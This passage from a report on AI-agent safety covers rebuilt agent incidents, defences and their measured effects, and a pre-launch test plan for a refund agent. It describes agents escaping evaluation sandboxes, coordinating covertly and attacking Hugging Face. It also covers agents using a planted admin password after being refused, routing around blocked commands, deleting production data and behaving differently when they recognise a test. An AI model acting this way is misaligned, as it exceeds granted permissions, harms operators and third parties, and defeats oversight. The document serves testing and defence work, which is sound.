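The researchers tested the rule and the safe path only in rebuilds that had them, so small differences between rows may not mean much, but large ones are informative. The neutral note rules out the possibility that extra text of any kind makes an agent more careful. In the Replit rebuild, the effective note warned that the tests would drop the production database. Telling an agent what an action would do worked better than repeating that the action wasn't allowed.

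The results for safe paths suggest that agents tend to take the most direct route they know. Providing a command that ran the tests on a temporary database helped little unless the user mentioned it. A company that builds a safe procedure but leaves the dangerous one available shouldn't assume its agents will find the safe one.

Hazard warnings are limited because someone has to know about the hazard first. In the Replit rebuild, anyone able to write the warning could also give the tests their own database, which would protect the live records even if the agent ignored the warning. Warnings seem most useful where a tool can calculate a command's effect automatically, for instance by counting the rows it would delete.

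The researchers also took 208 harmful sessions back to just before the first harmful step and let the model choose again five times. They then repeated this with one edit at a time to what the model had read. In 118 sessions, at least one edit cut the harm by half or more. In most of those, the user's task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard. In another 42 sessions, the agent had seen the hazard and acted anyway, and no edit reduced the harm that much. Gemini and DeepSeek accounted for 37 of these.

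They applied the same method to a much larger incident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking skills coordinated on an improvised message board, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The rebuild covered only the coordination. They ran 70 agents and withheld from half of them a key needed to finish the task. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key asked for help there. When the same line listed a read-only copy, no agent posted. In another run, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted even though their prompt prohibited messages to other workers. That run also included a sentence about scoring that the original reports lacked, which may have increased the pressure to finish.

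### Defences in the rebuilds

About half of the rebuilds also ran with defences taken from the incident reports or from vendors' fixes. Adding up the sessions of all five models gives these totals:

| Defence | Harmful sessions | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, labels or a monitoring model | 26 of 198 | 0–28% |
| Checks on tools, such as narrower credentials or spending caps | 26 of 730 | 2–5% |
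| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | 0% |
| Tracking where data came from and where it goes | 0 of 141 | 0% |

These rates are low, but the researchers tried the defences on different sets of rebuilds, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. It also doesn't give the harm rate for each set without a defence, and a defence tried mostly on rebuilds that rarely caused harm would have a low rate even if it did little.

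The simulated user approved only the actions that the task had asked for. It was a nearly ideal approver, never tired or distracted, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how real people would perform. GPT-5.6-luna completed a smaller share of tasks when it had to ask for confirmation, 7 of 27 (26%) compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a defence. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent waited at the confirmation or that the simulated user refused a step the task needed. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without it, but this comparison again pools different rebuilds.

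One rebuild directly compared two ways of checking a tool whose description had changed after approval. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the system recognised the tool by its name, and in none of 16 when it checked a digital fingerprint of the description at every call. The fingerprint covered only the description, so it wouldn't by itself detect a change in the tool's code like the one in postmark-mcp.

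Rephrased attacks weakened some of the defences, particularly checks that recognised a harmful action by its form. The researchers did not test rephrased attacks against the simulated user, so its clean record comes from an easier test.

### From the rebuilds to real products

The rates in the rebuilds may be higher or lower than the rates for agents in ordinary use. The rebuilds concentrate on incidents that someone thought worth reporting, which are presumably more dangerous than typical work. They also use made-up data, simulated services and one simple agent program instead of the products that companies run.

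To check the effect of that program, Wang and colleagues tested two shipped products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, on ten rebuilt incidents with approval prompts switched off. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, all from the same incident, in which an agent copied empty placeholders for files stored in iCloud, Apple's storage service, and then deleted the originals. Both products made that mistake every time. Neither caused harm in the other nine rebuilds, which included the Replit, Terraform and Kiro deletions.

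These results are reassuring about some well-known accidents, but with only three sessions per accident, a mistake that happens one time in five would be missed about half the time. The products' safeguards don't seem to explain the low numbers either, since the same two models caused harm in 3 and 4 of 30 sessions on the same ten incidents when run in the researchers' simple program.

Three runs per model is a small sample, but the main patterns held up when the researchers repeated 15 of the rebuilds 30 times each with GPT-5.6-luna. Every rebuild that had caused harm did so again, and the controls caused none in 600 sessions. However, repetition can't correct a faulty rebuild. Seven of the rebuilds that reproduced their incidents had no control that differed from the incident version only in the hazard, so other differences may explain part of the measured effect.

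The choice of details in a rebuild may cause more error than chance does. The researchers had a different model rebuild 11 incidents from their records without seeing the existing versions. The harm rates were similar, at 11 of 30 sessions for the new rebuilds and 11 of 33 for the old ones. But in 5 of the 11 cases, the two versions gave different results on whether the incident would repeat. The general finding that ordinary hazards lead current models to cause harm is therefore much better supported than the result for any single incident.

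## What to test before launch

Suppose a retailer wants an agent to handle refunds and expects it to issue 2,000 a day. The agent would read customers' messages and photos, look up their orders in a database, send refund requests to the payment provider and email a reply. This ordinary design combines text from strangers with access to private records and the power to move money.

Before testing, the retailer has to decide what counts as harm. For this agent, it is harmful to refund the wrong person, the wrong amount or the same order twice, to reveal another customer's details, or to make any change the request didn't call for. The retailer should also write down in advance which results would stop the launch, because a team with a deadline can usually find a reason to excuse a failure it has just seen.

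### Eight checks

The testers work in a staging copy that uses the payment provider's test mode. They should first make sure that the copy can't reach anything real, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the middle of a test. The checks then run in this order:

| Check | Question | Method | Result that blocks launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | What could the agent change with every credential it holds or can find? | List each token's permissions, then search everything the agent can read for other secrets | A credential that nobody can explain, or one that allows more than refunds need |
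| Ordinary hazards | Do normal requests cause damage? | Run routine cases with a hazard present and again without it | Any serious harm, or clearly more minor harm with the hazard than without |
| Hostile text | Can a stranger's words move money or reveal records? | Plant instructions in every channel the agent reads | The agent pays or informs an attacker, or the limits would let an obedient agent lose more than the retailer accepts |
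| Components | Does the live agent run the code that the testers approved? | Record a hash of each part, alter one part and start the agent | The agent starts with the altered part |
| Limits | Do the payment provider and database refuse forbidden actions? | Send forbidden requests directly, using the agent's credentials | Either system accepts one |
| Recovery | Can staff repair what the agent could damage? | Damage the copy, restore it and compare | Missing records, leftover accounts, or a backup that the agent could delete |
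| Stopping | Can staff stop the agent partway through a job? | Revoke its credentials while refunds are waiting | A refund goes through after the agreed time |
| Logs | Can an outsider tell the agent's actions from a person's? | Ask a colleague to trace a mixed set of refunds | A refund with no clear origin, or a log that the agent can edit |

The retailer can run the checks on reach, components, limits and recovery without the model. These checks should therefore produce the same result every time, and the retailer can run them before choosing a model.

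### Finding credentials and ordinary hazards

The inventory of what the agent can reach should start from its credentials rather than its list of tools. Testers check each token's permissions with the service that issued it, then search files, settings, database tables and old support messages for other secrets.

Watching the agent is a poor substitute for this search. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database, what decides the damage?*, gave database tasks to four small models that run on a laptop. They planted an administrator's password in an application table and built one task to tempt the agents into using it. No agent found the password in any of that task's 288 trials. But across all 4,032 trials with restricted accounts, agents used it 24 times, mostly after the database had refused something they tried. Qwen3.5-9B saw the password in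 70 trials and used it in 20 of them. Testers who relied on the task built to tempt the agents would have concluded that the password was safe where it was.

Ordinary hazards are conditions that turn a reasonable request into damage. The retailer could test its refund agent with two customers who have the same name, an order paid with two cards, and a message that the customer sent twice. It should also test what the agent does when it can't look up an order, because the agent might guess. Ezell and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a support agent usually gives accurate advice based on customers' order histories but gives generic advice when a rate limit blocks the lookup.

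A timeout can be more expensive, because the agent may resend a refund request if the provider accepts it but the reply never arrives. Jarmak recommends recording an identifier before the first attempt and reusing it for every retry, so that the receiving system can return the earlier result instead of repeating the action. To test this, the retailer can cut the connection just after the provider accepts a refund and count the payments.

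Defaults also need testing. In the study by Kaya and colleagues, the production data on Valkey, a database often used for fast temporary storage, was in database 0, where every connection starts. In 23 of the 57 Valkey trials that lost protected data, a command meant for staging emptied production. Incomplete instructions can do similar damage. One task was to remove everything from production except the tables on a list, but the list left out a backup copy. Agents with the standard permissions deleted protected rows in 81% to 83% of those trials on PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQLite. The retailer's equivalent might be "close every request older than 30 days", which could include requests still in dispute.

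Each hazard needs a matched control, as in ROGUE-AI. The incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt could serve as reusable test cases. Testers should score each run by comparing the database and the payment ledger before and after it. Kaya and colleagues marked every 50th production row and had a program check for damage. They also damaged each database beforehand to confirm that the program would detect it. The retailer can do the same by issuing a wrong refund by hand. Agents' own reports can't replace these checks, because they were missing or unusable after at least a fifth of the damaging trials, usually because the agent had run out of turns.

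### Hostile text and altered parts

An attacker could place instructions for a refund agent in the body of a message, the subject line, the account name, a product review, the text in a photo of a damaged item or the tracking notes that a courier's system returns. Testers should try each channel separately, with several wordings, because a model that ignores an instruction in an email may follow it in a photo. They should also try false claims, such as that a manager has already approved the refund.

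Since no current model resists every injection, testers should also find the worst case by replacing the model with a short script that follows every instruction in the planted text. If the script can send $5,000 to a stranger, a model that follows the same instructions could too. The retailer can then decide whether it could bear that loss, without estimating how often the model would follow such instructions.

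The components check uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. If anyone alters the file, the hash changes. Kaya and colleagues recorded a hash for every database image and model file they used. The retailer can do the same for its prompt, tool code and tool descriptions, then change one character in any of them and see whether the agent still starts.

The retailer can't compute the hash of a model that runs on the developer's servers, or of a tool on someone else's machine. For those parts, the retailer can stay on a fixed version where the supplier allows it and rerun a standard set of cases every day to look for changes in behaviour.

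### Limits, repairs and the off switch

The system that receives an agent's requests has to enforce the limits on them, because a tool's label doesn't. The Model Context Protocol lets a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that the protocol's specification treats these marks as hints. Testers should therefore bypass the model and use the agent's own credentials to request a refund larger than the order, a refund to a new card and the deletion of an order.

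Testers should also check whether an agent can get around a block by another method. When the database refused to let agents empty or drop a table in one command, some deleted rows from it instead. Kaya and colleagues counted this in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. A retailer that caps each refund at $200 should test what happens when the agent requests five refunds of $190 for one order.

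Permissions can also stay in force after the decision to grant them is out of date. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies describe a support system in which a company gives an outside scheduling component broad access at start-up. The agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions after an attacker takes over the component, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Testers can check for this by withdrawing a permission during a session and confirming that the next request fails.

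Limits on the agent may work differently in staging than on the live service. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports that its sandboxes don't fully reproduce cloud permissions, shared accounts or long-running services. A payment provider's test mode may differ from its live service in similar ways. To check, the retailer can repeat a few forbidden requests on the live service, using small orders it placed itself.

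For the recovery check, staff need to have restored a backup, not just made one. Kaya and colleagues applied a library of 22 scripted mistakes to four databases and restored each from the minimum backup its vendor documents. They recovered every protected row. However, on MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes survived the restore, so testers should compare accounts and permissions as well as records. The researchers made each backup just before the mistake, with no genuine orders in between, so their result shows that the vendors' procedures work, but not how much data a busy shop would lose.

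Recovery may also have to be fast. ClickHouse, another database in the study, lets users recover a dropped table for only 480 seconds by default. Jarmak also warns that a recovery procedure can pass its test while depending on credentials whose theft would make recovery impossible. Testers should therefore restore the copy as if everything the agent could reach were gone.

Restoring a database doesn't bring back refunded money. If the retailer restores last night's copy, orders refunded today will no longer be marked as refunded, and the agent may refund them again. The recovery test isn't complete until staff have matched the restored orders against the payment provider's records.

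To test whether they can stop the agent, staff queue several hundred refunds, revoke the agent's credentials and count the refunds that still go through. Closing the agent's window may leave scheduled jobs and queued requests running, and some tokens keep working until they expire. The agent also needs credentials that nothing else uses. If the website's checkout uses the same token, revoking it would stop sales, so staff might hesitate while the refunds continue.

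For the last check, a colleague who took no part in the tests receives a list of 20 refunds, some issued by staff and some by the agent. For each refund, the colleague has to find out who or what issued it, who requested it, and what text the agent had read beforehand. Ezell and colleagues recommend that deployers keep activity logs and information about the system and its tools, because public reports rarely contain enough detail to establish what caused an incident. The agent must not be able to edit these logs. In another scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, an insider asks a software-updating agent to clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it.

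### How many clean runs are enough

The tests that do involve the model produce a count, such as no harmful actions in 300 runs. Suppose each run has the same probability p of a harmful action and the runs are independent. The probability of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a result this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

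For an agent that issues 2,000 refunds a day, this gives:

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Harmful refunds a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 190 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.2 |

The actual harm rate may be far below the upper bound, or even zero. But 300 clean runs are compatible with 20 harmful refunds a day, and 30,000 are compatible with one every five days. To show that the agent makes fewer than one harmful refund a year on average, the retailer would need about 2.2 million clean runs, which is as many refunds as it issues in three years.

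Some proposed standards are stricter than most companies could verify through repeated test runs. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Princeton argued for 99.9% to 99.999% reliability in critical infrastructure. Demonstrating 99.999% would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of one case are not. Kaya and colleagues found that repeating a task with a different random seed gave the same outcome in 94% to 96% of cases. Each database had 432 trials per permission setting, but they say these amount to about a dozen independent units, because rewordings of a task also behaved almost alike. If the retailer runs 12 scenarios 25 times each, perhaps only 12 of the 300 runs are independent, which would raise the upper bound from 1% to about 22%. Extra runs are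 most useful when they use different orders, customers and complaints.

Fixing a fault also restarts the count of clean runs. If a team finds one harmful refund, edits the prompt and reruns only the failed case, it can't add the earlier clean runs to the new ones, because the earlier runs came from a different agent.

The bound hardly applies to attacks, because it assumes the test cases are a random sample of what the agent will meet. Attackers choose their messages, and one who finds a wording that works can send it again from a hundred accounts.

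### What the retailer has to rule out by design

Whether 300 clean runs are enough depends on what a failure would cost. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes grading agents' actions by severity and notes that the same kind of privacy harm can be a reversible draft or an irreversible disclosure. If the retailer's likely mistake is a wrong refund of $40, then 20 a day would cost $800, which it might accept while it watches for errors. It could not accept even a small daily chance of any of the following:

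- a payment to an account other than the one that paid for the order
- total refunds on an order that exceed its price
- refunds to thousands of customers at once
- access to the records of customers who haven't contacted the agent
- deletion of orders or backups
- changes to the agent's own permissions, spending limits or logs

No practical number of test runs can show that a model will never attempt these actions, so the retailer has to block them or limit the loss. The payment provider can refuse to send a refund to any card except the one used for the purchase. The database can release only the records of the customer who is writing in, as long as ordinary software, not the model, verifies who that is. Without a daily ceiling on refunds, 2,000 refunds of $200 would cost $400,000 in a day. If refunds normally total $80,000 a day, a ceiling of $100,000 would cut that worst case by three-quarters.

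These limits are also much easier to test. A tester can send the provider one direct request to pay a new card and see whether it goes through, but no number of conversations with the model would show that it will never send such a request.

Sampling is still the right method for mistakes that no fixed rule can catch. For example, a customer may lie about a broken lamp, and the agent may accept the claim. Human staff make this mistake too, so the retailer can compare the agent's error rate with theirs and decide whether the difference is acceptable.

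### When a model recognises the test

A clean test result is weaker evidence if the model behaved well because it recognised the test. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. The model's outputs may not reveal this. *ML DIGEST* (2026), a research newsletter from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, summarises a paper in which a method for examining a model's internal activity found signs that the model had recognised a test, although it never mentioned one in its outputs.

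Suppose the refund agent recognises 90% of the test runs as tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 30 of its 300 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to 9.5%. Testers don't know what percentage of runs the agent recognises, so they can't correct for it.

An agent that recognizes that it is being tested can also look worse than it is. If it believes the customers are invented, it may reasonably treat a wrong refund as harmless, even though it would be more careful with real money.

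The retailer can reduce the problem by making tests look like ordinary work. Its test orders should have the misspellings, irrelevant details and odd prices of real ones, and the prompt shouldn't mention a test. It can also run the same cases twice, once with obvious signs of a test, such as customers named Test User, and once without. If the agent is noticeably more careful when the signs are present, the retailer has less reason to trust its other clean results. If the agent behaves the same way both times, that is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

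Checks that don't involve the model work the same whether or not it detects that it is being tested. For example, a payment provider set to refuse new cards will refuse them in either case.

### What published benchmarks measure

Published benchmarks can help the retailer choose a model and think of test cases. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, is probably the best known for agents. It measures whether an agent completes a user's task and whether it obeys an attacker's instruction hidden in the results of a tool call. An agent could get a perfect score and still refund an order twice, because that mistake can happen without an attacker.

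Several newer benchmarks measure accidental harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks to 11 models and checked whether each run finished the job and whether it took an action the user hadn't authorised. Unauthorised actions occurred in 15.2% of runs, and the rate differed by a factor of 4.7 between models with similar task success. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% otherwise. For a refund agent, an ambiguous request might be "please refund my last order" from someone who placed two on the same day.

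Other benchmarks test for different kinds of mistakes. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) uses 69 families of vague requests about computer operations and counts wrong targets separately from actions that go too far. Its agents couldn't ask for confirmation, so it may overstate the risk for an agent that can ask the customer which order to refund. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) checks for actions outside the task in 500 harmless scenarios. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) pairs each task's usual correctness test with a program that checks for harm, and that pairing is a good model for the retailer's own test cases.

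In *SEAM* (2026), the agent can recognize the danger only by combining two facts that are each harmless alone, such as an allergy on one screen and an ingredient on another. Similarly, an agent could read a refund request and a note that the customer's bank has already reversed the payment, fail to connect them, and pay the customer twice. *BARC-Bench* (2026), which uses 110 ordinary workplace requests, found that agents often saw a relevant restriction but failed to apply it. Its main score measures whether an agent stays safe consistently. This is a demanding standard, since an agent that is safe in 95% of independent runs would complete five runs safely only 77% of the time.

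*APEX-Harm* (2026) covers both kinds of danger with 180 tasks in simulated offices, where the researchers planted sensitive emails, injected instructions and harmful scripts among 115 to 328 files per task.

None of these rates predicts what will happen at the retailer, because no public benchmark includes the retailer's tokens or payment account. Kaya and colleagues report that every model in *SABER* took harmful actions more than 54% of the time, compared with 15.2% in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, but the two benchmarks use different tasks and definitions of harm.

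### When to test again

The retailer doesn't have to repeat every check after every change. A reasonable rule is to repeat the ones whose answer the change could affect:

| Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, version or settings | Ordinary hazards, hostile text |
| Edited prompt or refund policy | Ordinary hazards, hostile text |
| New, updated or renamed tool | All except recovery, and recovery too if the tool can delete or overwrite anything |
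| New or wider permission | All except components |
| Narrower permission | Reach, ordinary hazards, limits |
| New database or backup arrangement | Reach, ordinary hazards, limits, recovery |

Small edits to a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that in the tests of overeager agents, removing a sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. Someone tidying the retailer's prompt could easily delete such a sentence as redundant. Ezell and colleagues report that in May 2025, after someone changed the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok to require a particular answer on one political topic, it began raising a related claim in unrelated conversations.

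Adding a tool calls for a retest, because the agent may not ask for confirmation before using it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* reports that when models were trained without seeing labels for dangerous tools, their requests for confirmation depended on the tools' names and became much less frequent when the names were unfamiliar. Tightening permissions also calls for a retest, because the agents that used the planted password mostly did so after a refusal.

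When a supplier updates a hosted model without notice, the retailer can't retest it first. The retailer has to rely on its daily test cases to detect the change, and on the payment limits to limit losses until then.

### How the plan compares with official guidance

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Giskard (2025), which sells AI testing tools, gives the full list. Four entries match checks in the plan fairly closely: goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, and supply-chain weaknesses. Tool misuse can also happen without an attacker, as a result of ambiguous prompts or excessive permissions, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

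OWASP's list also includes risks that the retailer may need to test for. If the agent keeps notes about customers, a tester should check for memory poisoning by planting a false note in one session and looking for its effects in the next. If a fraud-detection agent sends it messages, the retailer should test whether someone can forge them. But the list ranks vulnerabilities, and none of its ten headings is about restoring a backup or stopping an agent, so a retailer that used it as a complete test plan could leave out both.

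The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) comes closer to a procedure. Red teaming means imitating an attacker to find weaknesses. A summary page, *Cloud Security Alliance (CSA)*, lists 12 categories of threat and four phases of work: preparation, execution, analysis and reporting. The guide is useful for organising tests of hostile text, but the retailer would still need its own cases for timeouts, duplicate messages and vague requests, which can occur without an attacker.

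The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far mostly collected views. In January, it used the Federal Register (2026) to ask for evidence on securing agents. According to NIST's summary of the replies, commenters widely agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting for agents. By May, NIST staff had started on sets of baseline controls for particular kinds of AI system, including agents, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

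The Technology Policy Institute reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. A wrong refund issued with a valid token might not count as an incident under those definitions, so the retailer should state in its own plan that it does.

The strictest advice comes from six national cyber agencies, in joint guidance that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. They say that organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A refund agent handles personal data and money, so on a literal reading the retailer shouldn't connect it at all. A more permissive reading is that firm limits on payees, amounts and records could make the task low-risk. The retailer would then have to show before launch that the limits work,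 using the direct requests to the payment provider and database.

### What the law requires

The law requires less than this guidance recommends. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation applies to an agent that handles customers' records. It requires security suited to the risk, including, where appropriate, regular testing of whether the security measures work, but it doesn't prescribe any particular test for agents.

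The EU's AI Act places most testing duties for high-risk systems on their providers. An organisation that deploys such a system will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. These duties aren't in force yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. An ordinary refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but an agent that assessed customers' creditworthiness generally would.

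No general US federal law requires a retailer to test an agent before launch, and NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies.

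## Restricted permissions and sandboxes

When a test finds that an agent can do too much damage, the organisation has to take some of its power away. People use the word "sandbox" loosely for several ways of doing this, but they limit different things, and an agent can have one without the others. For the agent that repairs the invoice job, they might look like this:

| Safeguard | What it limits | For the invoice agent |
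|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The files, networks and services a program can touch | Its commands can change only the project folder and connect only to the database |
| Least privilege | What an account may do | Its database account can read every table but delete only from the billing table |
| Separate environment | Whether the live system is within reach | It works on a copy of the database, with passwords that don't open the original |
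| Reversible operations | How long damage lasts | Staff can recover deleted rows for a week |

### What each safeguard stops

The operating system usually enforces a sandbox, so the limits hold even if the model ignores its instructions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Claude Code's sandbox. A command can change files only in the current project folder, and the same limits apply to any program it starts. Network traffic must pass through a program outside the sandbox, which checks each destination and asks the user about new ones. Anthropic argues that a sandbox must limit both file and network access, because an agent with free network access could send a stolen login key to an attacker, and one with free access to files could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

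*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) describes an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home folder instead, because the command line reads "~" as that folder. A sandbox that allowed changes only in a project folder would have blocked this. But it wouldn't stop the invoice agent from deleting the wrong rows from the live billing table, because this kind of sandbox checks only whether the agent may connect to the database.

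The database or cloud service enforces least privilege by checking what the account behind each request may do. With a token that could only manage domains, PocketOS's agent could not have deleted the volume. However, an agent can still misuse a permission it needs. If its job is to delete duplicates, it must be able to delete rows, and it may pick the wrong ones. Kodathala concedes that his gateway can't stop a destructive action the user is allowed to take, or a series of permitted calls that together cause harm. The check also has to cover every route the agent can take. When he tested two agent programs with their own shell, file and web tools still switched on, the model used those tools and never went through the gateway.

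A separate environment gives the agent a copy to work on, with its own data and accounts. If Replit's agent had been working on such a copy, its database command would have wiped only test records. The separation fails if anything in the copy gives access to the live system, as the stray token did at PocketOS. Even with full separation, a script that deletes the wrong rows in staging will probably do the same in production if nobody notices the mistake before running it there.

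Reversible operations let someone undo damage, though they don't prevent it. The system may delay a deletion (Railway's delay is 48 hours), keep snapshots of earlier states, or hold proposed changes until someone commits them. A delay only helps if somebody notices the damage in time. Among the cases from Zhong and colleagues in which it was known whether and when users noticed, most noticed at once, but 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware, typically because an agent had quietly leaked a password or key, which restoring a snapshot can't undo.

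One safeguard can also limit the damage if another fails. In the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic keeps the developer's real GitHub credentials outside the sandbox. The agent sends its requests, with a weaker credential, to a separate program. That program attaches the real token only after checking the request. For instance, it checks that the agent is changing only the branch (a parallel version of the code) set up for it. An attacker who took over the sandbox would not find the real token there.

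### Reports of lost and leaked files

A study by Zhong and colleagues of 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files gives some idea of how often each kind of protection fails. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and come mostly from GitHub. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe a demonstrated attack, and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated effect. The researchers labelled the first 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

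Much of the harm was to files inside the project, where a sandbox has to let a coding agent write. Of the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved files outside the project, and the rest involved only files inside it. Overwriting files (44%) was slightly more common than deleting them (39%), so blocking deletion alone would leave much of the problem. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved permanent loss or an irreversible effect, such as a leaked password.

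The model contributed to 168 of the 290 reports. It took a wrong action in 130 of them and followed injected instructions in only 21. Weaknesses in the harness contributed to more reports, 218, with some reports having several causes. In 77 reports, the harness restricted its own file tools but not the command line, so the agent could use the command line to do what the file tools blocked. In another 52, a filter checked the wording of a command. A filter that recognises the usual command for deleting a file will miss most of the many other ways a program can delete it.

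Sandboxes contributed to 41 reports, partly because they were so strict that they blocked test suites, builds and other legitimate work. Some harnesses then offered to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, and after seeing this offer enough times, users switched the sandbox off. The researchers compared six major coding agents. Three left the sandbox off unless the user enabled it, two had it on but could offer to run failed commands outside it, and one had no sandbox. An organisation that believes its developers work in sandboxes should therefore check the developers' settings.

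As with approval in the incident registry, these reports can't show how often sandboxes work, because prevented accidents seldom become public.

### Holding changes back

Zhong and colleagues also built YoloFS, a filesystem (the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files) that combines some of these safeguards. Its name refers to "YOLO mode", slang for running an agent without approval prompts. In one of their tests, Claude Code ran a formatting script that was supposed to tidy some code but also deleted documentation:

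1. The script rewrote two source files and deleted two documentation files. YoloFS saved the new versions separately, marked the deleted files as absent and left all the originals on the disk.
2. After the command finished, YoloFS took a snapshot and gave the agent a list of what had changed.
3. The agent saw the deletions, investigated them and returned to the snapshot from before the command.
4. It then read the script and concluded that it was destructive.

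If the agent had accepted the deletions, the user could still have rejected them at the end of the session, because only the user can commit changes to the original files.

This method can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS prompts the user before a program opens certain files, such as those in the home folder. The user's answer can become a rule for that file or folder. The rule applies whatever command the agent uses, which avoids the main weakness of command filters.

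The researchers compared Claude Code with and without YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, and on 112 routine file tasks:

| Result | Claude Code alone | With YoloFS |
|---|---|---|
| Damage reached the original files | 10 of 11 tasks | 0 of 11 |
| Agent asked the user before running the command | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Agent undid the damage itself | 0 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
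| Success on routine tasks | 98% | 99% |
| User interactions per routine task | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The agent's 8 corrections are the most interesting result, because the researchers hadn't told it to look for damage and a list of what a command had done was enough to prompt the corrections. This fits the finding from the rebuilt incidents that information about consequences works better than a repeated rule, although in those incidents the information came before the action.

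The zero in the first row follows from the design, since YoloFS holds back every change. In practice, the protection depends on whether users would reject the damage that the agent accepted. In the other three tasks, the damage looked like part of the job. One deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, which the agent treated as normal. The study can't show whether a person would have caught this, because a program played the user and answered prompts by a fixed policy. The test projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code. A missing folder is easy to spot in a project that small, but a developer looking through thousands of changed files could miss it.

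YoloFS read and wrote files about as fast as an ordinary Linux filesystem, and committing more than 100,000 files added only 3.5 seconds. Its main limitation is that it protects only files on the machine where the agent runs. It would not have held back the deletion at PocketOS, because the agent sent that request to Railway over the internet. Zhong and colleagues suggest that databases and cloud services could adopt the same approach, but they haven't tested this.

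### What an 84% drop in prompts measures

Claude Code normally asks before it changes a file or runs most commands. Inside the sandbox, it can run commands without asking. Anthropic reports in its 2025 post that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

This figure measures interruptions, not safety, although Anthropic says that sandboxing "safely" reduces prompts. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands that would each have caused a prompt, and two of them would delete unsaved work in the project folder. Without a sandbox, the developer might refuse one deletion and miss the other. With the sandbox, 840 of the commands run without a prompt, and both deletions could be among them because the sandbox allows changes in that folder. In that case, prompts would fall by 84%, but harmful deletions would rise from one to two.

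If the two commands would instead have deleted files outside the project, the sandbox would block both, including the one the developer missed. The 84% would be the same in either case.

Anthropic's post doesn't show that sandboxing reduces harm, because it doesn't count damaging actions in similar work with and without a sandbox. The researchers who rebuilt incidents did count harm under limits on tools, but they had no matching baseline. Fewer interruptions are still useful, because developers who can work comfortably in a sandbox have less reason to turn it off.

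### When isolation fails

A sandbox or separate environment also has to actually isolate the agent. In July 2026, two leading AI developers discovered that theirs had failed to do so.

When OpenAI measured how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, it relied on sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents could install software through an internal package service, which fetched packages from outside. OpenAI describes this setup in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report.

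| What OpenAI assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| The package service would give agents software and nothing else | The service had its own internet connection, and agents used it to reach the internet |
| Agents in separate sandboxes could not communicate | They left messages for one another in the package service |
| The sandbox, which OpenAI had tested, would hold | The package service had flaws that nobody knew about |
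| Repairs on 5 and 6 July had made it safe to resume testing | Agents had a new message board and internet access by 8 July |

The first two assumptions depended on the same service. If two barriers each fail in 1% of tests and their failures are independent, both will fail in 0.01% of tests. But if one shared component causes all the failures, both will fail in 1% of tests, and the second barrier adds nothing. OpenAI now recommends overlapping, independent controls and says that no single control should count as fully robust.

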